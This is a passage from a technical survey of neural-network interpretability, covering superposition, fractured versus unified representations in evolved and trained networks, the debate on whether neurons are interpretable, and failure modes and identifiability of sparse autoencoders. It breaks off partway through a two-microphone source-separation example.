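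The scheme fails when certain features occur together. If the features at 0 and 144 degrees are both on, their sum points exactly in the 72-degree direction, which belongs to a feature that is absent. The readout for the absent feature is 0.62, while the readout for each of the two present features is only 0.19. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together.

Merged features arise in the opposite way, from factors that always occur together. A cow-on-grass feature represents both factors with one direction, so choosing different directions cannot separate the cow from the grass. Under superposition, the cow and the grass can each have their own direction, even if every neuron contributes to both. Such neurons are mixed by the strict definition, which requires each coordinate to depend on one factor, but the features need not be. Sparse autoencoders are designed to undo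 this sharing of neurons.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) describe a different problem, which they call the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if a network handles one regularity with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation. "Entangled" here describes how the network computes its output as well as which factors each coordinate carries.

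A drawing of two eyes shows what fracture means. Let B(u) be a symmetric bump that is zero except when u is close to 0. These two formulas draw the same eyes, at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5:

- Unified: B(|x| − 0.5)
- Fractured: B(x − 0.5) + B(x + 0.5)

Changing 0.5 to 0.6 in the first formula moves both eyes outwards, while changing one of the numbers in the second moves only one eye.

Kumar and colleagues compared real networks of this sort. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel draws one picture. Every neuron also has a value at every pixel, so the researchers could draw what each neuron computes.

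One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the software produced the next generation by randomly changing the parents' networks, sometimes adding neurons or connections. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in standard layers without changing what it computes, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull. The two networks produce effectively identical pictures.

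The networks look very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists. Its neurons produce only 24 distinct pictures, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the left and right sides don't match until the output layer, and the twelve layers before it contain a patchwork of fine patterns that look little like a skull.

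The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry. The same contrast appeared with a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side, but in the trained one, weights that changed the apple's size also changed its stem.

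The order of discovery probably explains much of this. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors between the 20th and 36th steps, long before any of them resembled a skull, and later networks inherited it. Gradient descent was applied directly to the finished picture, and the loss did not reward finding symmetry first. Using an evolutionary algorithm may not be enough either. An earlier experiment used the same algorithm with Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, and it produced networks much larger than the originals. Kumar and colleagues therefore suspect that the fixed target is more to blame than gradient descent itself.

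### How much the skulls prove

The comparison shows that two networks can produce the same output for every input and still be organized very differently. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such representations as equivalent under observation but different under intervention. Testing more pixels would not reveal the difference, just as more pictures did not reveal a rotation of Gaussian factors.

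It is much weaker evidence about what gradient descent usually does. Kumar and colleagues examined three pictures, each drawn by a tiny network, and judged the neuron pictures by eye, without scoring fracture or entanglement numerically. They also chose which weight changes to display, but they published the complete set and say they tried to show both methods at their best while keeping the examples representative.

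The way the evolved networks were selected is a more serious problem. Most networks of this kind produce shapeless blobs, and the skull, butterfly and apple are among the notable successes of a large community of users. An earlier study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune found that well-organized networks were common on Picbreeder, so these three are probably not unusual in being well organized. But Picbreeder's users were also selecting, without knowing it, for the property that the weight test measures. Each generation consisted of random variations on its parents, so a network whose weights produced orderly variations would have had more attractive offspring, and therefore more descendants. The networks trained by gradient descent were each fitted to a single picture, with no information about which variations would look sensible.

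A fairer test would be to train a network on many variations of a skull. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on two skulls, then four, then eight, and acknowledge that the network might at some point switch to a unified representation. They leave this experiment for future work.

They checked two other explanations. The first was that the unusual units of the Picbreeder networks caused the disorder, but networks built only from ReLUs, the standard nonlinear units, gave similarly disordered results. The second was that the trained network is well organized, but along directions that don't coincide with its neurons. Principal component analysis made its features look only slightly more orderly, and changing the weights in random directions still distorted the skull.

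The second check is not conclusive. In the fractured drawing of two eyes, the direction that changes the two numbers by equal and opposite amounts moves both eyes symmetrically. In a network with thousands of weights, a random direction would almost never come close to an orderly one like this. The check shows that orderly directions are rare in the trained network, but some may exist, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not search every choice of axes.

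### From skulls to language models

The claim that large trained networks contain mixed features is a conjecture, and most of the evidence for it comes from the models' behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at chosen positions in a list but not the words at chosen positions in a sentence. Its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

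Kumar and colleagues infer that these models had separate mechanisms for what should have been one operation, but other explanations are possible. GPT-3 may have had a single mechanism for addition and passed it the wrong numbers when the objects were animals. In the sentence task, replacing "I" with "you" makes the next word, "am", ungrammatical, so a strong tendency to produce grammatical text could have led the model to change a word it should have left unchanged. The researchers see this too as a hint of entanglement, but it doesn't show that the model had two procedures for replacing items in a list.

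The models are also old, and GPT-4 already added up the animals correctly. Kumar and colleagues reply that a network can cover a domain perfectly while remaining fractured inside, as the network trained on the skull image does. That is true, but it means that behaviour alone can't refute the hypothesis, since failures count for it and successes don't count against it.

Studies of the models' internal computations are better evidence. A network trained on legal moves in the board game Othello learned to represent the state of the board. Later work found that it did so with many local rules, such as one that applies only when a piece has just been played on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. Anthropic's model Claude added 36 and 59 partly through a rule that about 40 plus about 50 is about 92. These are cases of fracture in larger networks, but they don't show how common fracture is.

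Kumar and colleagues also think superposition and polysemantic neurons are likely consequences of fractured and entangled circuits. If most neurons turned out to have one clear function, their hypothesis would lose this support.

### The case for readable neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the features are not mixed. He had helped to popularize the idea of polysemantic neurons, but now thinks the classic evidence for them was misread. For example, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026), the new explanation of the neuron that responds to both cats and cars is that it detects a V shape common to both.

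Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost no neuron in the original's last layer was easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the improved version. Across networks that differed 300-fold in size, neurons in the small ones responded to broader categories rather than to unrelated things. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, for example.

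The essay's main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, which count a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron in a small Anthropic model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

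Some of the change comes from newer models and better tools, and some from the definition. A neuron that detects one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as having two clean poles. A pole also counts as clean if its other functions grew out of its main one. In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The figure also depends on how many weak activations the auditor includes, and Cammarata describes it as a rough indication rather than a precise score.

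Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more exact tests on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper from Goodfire. They group a neuron's strong activations by the computation the neuron takes part in, and call each group a mode. Most neurons have a single mode or one that far outweighs the rest, but some are genuinely polysemantic.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using the description, a judge model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is lenient, because almost no random text fits a description such as "Colorado". Passages about neighbouring states would be harder to exclude. In a stricter test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per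 cent of the damage that replacing the strong activations could repair.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic's fellows programme, approach neurons from the other end. They study what a neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what activates it. In a language model, each layer adds its results to a running vector. A neuron's share of this is

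activation × w,

where w is a vector that training has fixed. The neuron can add more or less of w, or subtract it, but it cannot add anything else. Whether its contribution mixes unrelated concepts therefore depends on w and the sign.

Shone and Dunlap interpret w using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a linear map that translates a vector inside the model into the words that vector makes more likely. They report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

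One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic when judged by what activates it, but has a single function when judged by what it contributes. Both descriptions are correct, and they explain some of the difference between the old results and the new ones.

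The J-lens averages measurements over many positions in text, some of which are noisy enough to corrupt the result, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates*. They also describe an improved version.

Neurons are also useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

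### How many neurons does one word need?

The argument about sparsity, meaning that only a few neurons matter at any moment, has received the most detailed reply. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations for each token (a word or part of a word), and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few specialized groups of neurons. The test did not include a shared group that is always active.

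inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within it. Counting the shared group as well, Goodfire's model needed 12 per cent of its active neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If 3 per cent of those resisted explanation, as in Cammarata's estimate for a different model, some 8,600 unexplained neurons would help to predict a single token.

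In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai also found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. Goodfire's model may differ, because its router's choices depend much less on which token it receives. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure directly.

The choice of text could also affect the results. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used and proposes harder ones, including nonsense, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. Explanations would be most valuable for unusual inputs.

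Other critics doubt that readable neurons amount to understanding. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01 per cent of how leading models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be right, since a person can know what most of a network's neurons respond to without knowing how the network works.

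Researchers also risk finding meaning where there is none. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several standard methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They recommend testing every finding against an explicit alternative. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as one such comparison.

### What would settle the disagreement

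The two camps measure different things:

| Work | What the researchers examine | What counts as well organized |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | The picture after a change to the weights | Orderly changes that respect symmetry |
| Cammarata | Text that activates each pole of a neuron | One main job, with related offshoots |
| Tigges and colleagues | Computations a neuron takes part in | Few modes and a short, predictive description |
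| Shone and Dunlap | The vector a neuron adds | No two unrelated concepts at once |

A network can pass the last three tests and fail the first. In the fractured drawing, one neuron could draw the left eye and another the right. Each would have one job, and a short description would predict its behavior perfectly, but the network would have no mechanism for the symmetry between the eyes. The Othello network's rule about A4 is also easy to describe. So readable neurons are evidence against arbitrary packing but not against fracture.

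They also don't show that the features match the factors behind the data. Cammarata's broad car neuron merges many kinds of car, which may be harmless. A neuron that merges a disease with the hospital where doctors usually treat it would be harmful, but it could have an equally tidy description.

A test for fracture has to measure the same ability in different settings. One could switch off the neurons that matter most when a model adds up pencils, then measure how much worse it becomes at adding up pencils, adding up chickens and an unrelated task such as naming capital cities. If addition is unified and factored, both kinds of addition should get worse and naming capitals should not. If addition is fractured, the model should still be able to add up chickens. If it is entangled with other abilities, naming capitals should get worse too. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons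 with similar activations would give a baseline.

Shone and Dunlap switch neurons off to study how models recall facts, and their results show two ways this test could mislead. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so backup mechanisms could hide the effect of removing the main one. Also, a neuron that promotes the word "nine" in the output, like the one that promotes "John", could serve both kinds of addition even if the model calculated the sums separately. The test would therefore have to switch off only the neurons that calculate the sum, not those that only produce the answer.

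## Do sparse autoencoders recover a network's true features?

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to undo superposition, in which features share neurons. The SAE looks for feature directions in the network's activations. But like the network, it is trained by minimizing a loss, so it can have degenerate solutions of its own. Even if the network gives every feature its own direction, the SAE may merge two features, miss one in some of the inputs where it is present, or find different directions in different training runs.

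### The two-part loss

An SAE rewrites an activation vector a in two steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc(a − b) + c)

â = W_dec z + b

The encoder computes an activation zᵢ for each SAE unit, and the ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder multiplies each zᵢ by that unit's direction, a column of W_dec with length 1, and adds up the results. Training also sets the constant vectors b and c. There are usually many more units than neurons. The standard loss for one vector is

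‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, keeps most units at zero, and λ sets its weight.

The penalty can determine the orientation when reconstruction alone does not. Suppose a network has two perpendicular features of strength 1, f₁ and f₂, that never occur together. If each has its own unit, the penalty for reconstructing f₁ is λ. If the units' directions are instead (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2, reconstructing f₁ takes 0.71 of each, and the penalty rises to 1.41λ. Reconstructing f₂ would require a negative activation of the second unit, which the ReLU prevents.

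However, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, shrinking the activations also lowers the penalty, even if the same units stay active. For a single feature of strength 1, the loss (1 − z)² + λz is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2, so λ = 0.1 shrinks the activation to 0.95. A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more units than others, and JumpReLU gives each unit its own threshold.

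### Too few units: feature hedging

If a sparse autoencoder has fewer units than the network has features, it should ideally represent some features correctly and ignore the rest. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that training it to minimise reconstruction error pushes it to mix features instead.

Their simplest case has one unit and two perpendicular features of strength 1. f₁ occurs alone with probability 0.3 and together with f₂ with probability 0.1, and f₂ never occurs alone. The encoder and decoder use the same direction, and there is no sparsity penalty. If the unit's direction is f₁ cos θ + f₂ sin θ, the possible inputs give these errors:

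- For f₁ alone, the activation is cos θ and the squared error is sin²θ.
- For f₁ and f₂ together, the activation is cos θ + sin θ and the squared error is 2 − (cos θ + sin θ)², which equals 1 − sin 2θ.
- For an input with neither feature, the error is zero.

The expected loss is therefore

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ).

The loss is lowest when tan 2θ = 2 × 0.1/0.3, an angle of about 17 degrees. At this angle the loss is about 0.070, compared with 0.100 for the correct direction, f₁. The tilted unit reconstructs f₁ alone slightly worse but the pair much better. If the two probabilities are swapped, the best angle is about 40 degrees, and the loss there is 0.046, compared with 0.300 for f₁. Adding an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 to the original case moves the best direction by less than a fifth of a degree.

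Chanin and colleagues also trained one-unit SAEs on data in which the two features occurred together in other patterns. When f₂ sometimes occurred without f₁ but was more common with it, a strong enough penalty kept the unit from mixing the two. When f₂ was less common with f₁ than without it, the unit included a negative amount of f₂, and a stronger penalty did not help. SAEs with a unit for each feature learned both correctly despite these correlations.

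Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so hedging in one must be measured indirectly. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE, then continued training two versions of it, one with 64 added units and one without. If an old unit had mixed in part of a missing feature, its direction should lose that part once the feature has its own unit. The researchers measured how much the old units' directions changed along the new ones and subtracted the change along random directions.

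They ran the tests on Google's Gemma-2-2b, with SAEs of 128 to 65,536 units, and checked the results on Meta's Llama-3.2-1b. Hedging was much stronger in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 units or fewer, but it persisted even at 65,536. In one example, they added one unit to an SAE with 8,192. The new unit responded to links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old unit that lost the most along the new unit's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links.

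The measure shows that a unit's direction depends on which other units the SAE has. It doesn't show that the direction in the larger SAE is correct, because that SAE may still have too few units.

### Enough units: feature absorption

With enough units, a different fault appears. Suppose f₁ means "starts with S" and f₂ means "is the word 'short'". The correct solution uses two units for the word "short", with a total activation of 2. But the SAE can give the second unit the direction (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and switch the first one off whenever the word is "short". The second unit then reconstructs the vector perfectly with an activation of 1.41. This reduces the penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ, but the "starts with S" unit no longer fires on "short".

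Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues called this effect "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They first trained a small SAE on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the unit for the more general feature failed to fire in the presence of the narrower one, as expected. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features.

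They found the same fault in an SAE from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. One unit seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it stayed off for "short". A unit for forms of "short" turned on instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the first unit's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction.

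To test whether the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues asked it for the first letter of "short" and switched off individual units. Switching off the "short" unit had by far the largest effect. The effect almost disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" part of that unit's direction, so the model was using that part.

Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Changing the number of units or the sparsity did not eliminate it. Such gaps matter most when people use a unit as a detector. A unit that seems to track deception, for example, could fail to activate on the kinds of deception that have their own units.

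Feature splitting is a related but often harmless effect. One SAE had separate units for words starting with a capital L and words starting with a lowercase l. Together they still covered the letter, and each was easy to recognize.

Hedging and absorption differ in almost every respect:

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty |
| Features involved | Any correlated features, one of which has no unit | A specific feature that occurs only with a general one, both with units |
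| Symptom | A unit's direction includes part of another feature | The general unit is silent where the specific one is active |
| Effect of more units | Less hedging | More absorption |

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by training on the sum of the losses of several nested SAEs. For example, the first 128 units must reconstruct the activations on their own, as must the first 512, and so on. If the smallest group has a unit for "starts with S" but none for "short", its reconstruction gets worse when the "starts with S" unit fails to fire on "short". But the smallest group is a very narrow SAE, so it hedges. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso observe that hedging adds part of the specific feature to the general unit's encoder, while absorption subtracts it.

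They therefore gave the smaller groups less weight, so that the two errors would partly cancel. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect features. On Gemma-2-2b, giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one beat both ordinary and matryoshka SAEs on several measures. Higher weights worked better in one test, which involved removing an unwanted concept from a classifier, and the researchers could not explain why. They also showed that no single weight can always balance every pair of features.

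### How many units should be active?

An SAE can also mix features if too few of its units are active at once. Researchers call the average number of active units L0 and usually treat it as a free choice between sparser descriptions and better reconstruction.

The choice matters because an SAE can mix features even when it has enough units to represent them separately. Suppose that f₂ in the hedging example also occurs alone, with probability 0.1, and that the SAE has two units but may use only one at a time. When both features occur, one unit has to represent the pair. The best solution tilts the unit for f₂ about 32 degrees towards f₁, which lowers the loss from 0.100 to 0.038.

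Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with 50 artificial correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all of them. With an L0 of 18 it mixed some features but learned many correctly, and with an L0 of 5 every unit was wrong. Choosing an SAE by reconstruction error would favor this wrong one, which had a squared error of 2.73, over an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0 of 5, which had an error of 4.88.

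They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct solution is not a local minimum, so gradient descent moves away from it. In a smaller test with five features and a true L0 of 2, they started an SAE at the correct solution with its L0 set to 1.8, and training made it mix correlated features. Raising L0 later may not correct this. An SAE whose L0 started at 2 and rose to the correct value of 11 still ended with many wrong units, while one whose L0 started at 20 recovered the features.

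For real models, they suggest measuring the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. Mixing makes directions more alike, so this average should be low near the correct L0. On Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. When a classifier could use only a few SAE units, it also detected labelled concepts best at an L0 near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The average sometimes hardly changes over a wide range of L0, so it is better for ruling out low values than for finding the best one. The same L0 may also be too low for some units and too high for others.

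A high price on active units can make an SAE merge whole families of features. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family such as apple, banana and pear. Suppose every active unit costs λ, k members of the family are active, and α measures how far each lies from their shared direction. Separate units cost kλ, while one shared unit costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k. The shared unit is therefore cheaper when

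λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With three members and α = 0.5, this happens above λ = 0.375. The formula predicted the change to within 15 per cent in all 30 settings tested on artificial data. The paper calls this "absorption" too, although here the general feature replaces the specific ones.

### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE recovers a network's true features, retraining it should recover the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs that differed only in their random seed. For SAEs with about 131,000 units, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds.

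Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the problem for individual features. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 units on the same layer of GPT-2, and counted a feature as found again if another SAE had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. A feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs on average. The researchers called it stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The proportions depended on the type of SAE:

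| Type | Active units | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

More training reduced the instability, but about 8 per cent of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Removing the unstable features harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones to allow for their lower frequency. Word fragments often appeared in automatic explanations of unstable features, while phrases appeared more often in explanations of stable ones.

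However, the unstable features were not random, because different runs found different directions within much the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs found the plane consistently, but a feature in it reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. As with the rotated Gaussian factors, the data determined the space but not the axes. They don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

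Stability is worth measuring because SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable features, even though automatic explanations of their features could still score well. But a stable feature can also be wrong. SAEs trained from every seed can learn a "starts with S" feature that doesn't activate on "short", because this omission lowers the loss, and the faulty feature would then count as stable. The SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most stable, yet this penalty directly rewards absorption.

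### Which features can an optimal SAE contain?

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives feature splitting and absorption from the objective, without assuming that the network has any true features. The analysis covers reconstruction error with an L1 penalty and assumes an encoder that always finds the best activations.

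At an optimum, no small change to the activations can lower the loss. This restricts how any two units can be related. Let z₂ be the second unit's activation and m₂ its average, and suppose that it is sometimes zero. If θ is the angle between the two directions, −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values of

(z₂ − m₂)/m₂

that occur while the first unit is off. The same must hold with the units exchanged.

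If the first unit represents "dog" and the second "labrador", the second is off whenever the first is off, so the expression is always −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two units have the same direction. An optimal SAE therefore cannot have different directions for a general feature and a specific one that occurs only with it.

Splitting and absorption both avoid this problem. Splitting replaces "dog" with a separate unit for each breed. Absorption keeps a general unit but switches it off for labradors, so that it means "any other dog". In both cases, the units are never active together, so absorption is a form of splitting in which one unit covers all the other breeds. If "labrador" is on for 5 per cent of inputs with strength 1, the expression now ranges from −1 to 19 while the other unit is off, so the condition allows any angle.

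Correlated features can also be stable if each feature covers its full range while the others are off. This condition is similar to independent support.

A similar condition limits what an SAE can leave out. If it has a unit for "dog" but none for "labrador", the optimal "dog" unit must include part of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular. This is the hedging result, derived here from the general objective.

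Adding units doesn't recover the general feature under this objective. If an activation vector uses two perpendicular units, each with strength 1, replacing them with a single unit that points along the vector lowers the penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ. With unlimited units and near-perfect reconstruction, one optimal solution has a separate unit for every direction from the constant b to a data point, so it doesn't separate the features that make up the data.

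Dorrell checked about 3,700 units of an SAE trained on GPT-2 and found no pair that broke the condition on the SAE's own training data. Some pairs did break it on French and German text and on computer code. In code, for example, one unit was active wherever another was. Checking the condition can give a quick warning that an SAE no longer suits the data. But the condition is necessary, not sufficient, so an SAE can meet it and still have the wrong features. Dorrell tested only pairs and small sets of units, and the theory does not cover TopK or other specific encoders.

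### Features that persist as SAEs grow

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reach a more hopeful conclusion from different assumptions. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K "atomic" features from a fixed list, and that the features in any small set point in sufficiently distinct directions. If every combination of K features also occurs, with enough variety in their strengths, the list is essentially unique. No other list can describe the activations exactly with fewer features per input, and a shorter list would need at least twice as many for some inputs.

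They also prove that an SAE with too few units can still recover the most common features if no feature always accompanies another. Each recovered feature must be common enough relative to the combined frequency of the features left out. Another theorem covers hierarchies in which each general feature has two specific ones. A large enough SAE then has units that are active on nearly the right inputs for all three, although the units' directions may still be mixed.

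The apparent conflict with Dorrell's result comes from a difference in objectives. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active units but add no penalty for each one. If the limit leaves room for both "starts with S" and "short", switching one off doesn't improve the objective.

The experiments used two models that turn text into vectors, one from Google and one from Nvidia, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 to 131,072 units. About 70 per cent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 units had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. For principal component analysis, the figure was at most 15 per cent and usually close to zero.

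The researchers also tested known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. Average recovery at every level was best in the two largest SAE sizes. The unit for words beginning with "a" got worse as the SAE grew, then improved at the largest sizes. This dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many units per input as the largest. Like the results on L0, this suggests that researchers often cause splitting by allowing too few active units.

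The hierarchies are stronger evidence than the matches between SAEs because they have independent labels, whereas SAEs of different sizes could match because they share the same error. The assumptions are still hard to satisfy, since real text contains only a fraction of the possible feature combinations.

### Attempts at identifiable SAEs

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) look for conditions under which two training runs must agree. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give nearly the same directions and activations, up to reordering and changes of sign.

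Agreement on the directions is not enough. Suppose that two SAEs both have the perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂, as well as d₃ = (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and d₄ = (d₁ − d₂)/√2. Then

3d₁ + d₂ = 2.83d₃ + 1.41d₄.

Each side describes the vector exactly with two units, so one SAE may use the first pair and the other SAE the second. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some sets of directions, every continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but uses different units for some inputs.

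Their main condition excludes this. Take any two inputs and all the units that are active for either. Every combination z of activations for those units must satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖W_dec z‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

This condition means that the decoder must roughly preserve the length of z. In the example, subtracting one description from the other gives z = (3, 1, −2.83, −1.41). The decoder maps this nonzero vector to zero, so the condition fails for every δ below 1. In classical theory, a similar condition must hold for every possible combination of units. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that actual inputs produce, so it can be checked on data.

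By the theorem, if the condition holds, two SAEs with low enough reconstruction error must nearly agree. The theorem also assumes that the active units have varied strengths and occur in varied combinations. For example, every unit must have two inputs that share it and no other active unit. "Labrador" would fail this test if "dog" were always active with it.

In practice, Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a TopK SAE. They allowed negative activations, so that the SAE no longer needs separate units for opposite directions. They added a penalty for breaking the length condition. Finally, they replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its answer five times. The table gives the overlap between the active units of two runs, after matching their directions, on artificial data, the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2:

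| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.3% | 39.8% | 51.9% |
| Negative activations allowed | 48.7% | 63.1% | 52.4% |
| Length penalty added | 48.7% | 52.6% | 58.5% |
| Five-step encoder added | 99.7% | 37.5% | 35.6% |

The full method nearly solved the problem on artificial data. On both real models, it had the lowest reconstruction error but also the least overlap. However, its activations on Pythia varied less in size between runs than the TopK SAE's. Nelson and colleagues suspect the cause is that training fails to find the best solution, not that the encoder is too simple.

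As a more direct remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the remaining features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. The method requires several trained SAEs, and it cannot remove an error that all of them share.

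Proofs that an SAE recovers the true features need stronger assumptions about how the activations arise. According to Dorrell, *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves recovery for an approximate loss that is valid only when features are sparse enough. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a general method for deriving such guarantees. It treats concepts as hidden variables that generate the activations, and identifies which changes to the concepts are compatible with both the assumed distribution and the assumed way of mixing. The rotation of two Gaussian factors is compatible with both, so these assumptions don't rule it out. The paper's results assume that the whole distribution of activations is known, and don't establish which assumptions fit a language model.

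The theorem by Nelson and colleagues concerns agreement between runs, so it doesn't settle this either. Two SAEs can meet its conditions and agree perfectly even if the "starts with S" feature in both misses the word "short".

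## What extra information provably separates the factors?

Data from two different sets of conditions, called environments, can separate factors that data from either one alone would leave mixed. A proof of separation has to state what changes between environments, what stays the same, and how much mixing remains.

### Two environments and one linear map

Two people talk in a room with two microphones. Their voices, s₁ and s₂, are independent signals with mean 0, and each microphone records a weighted sum of them:

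x₁ = 2s₁ + s₂

x₂ = s₁ + s₂

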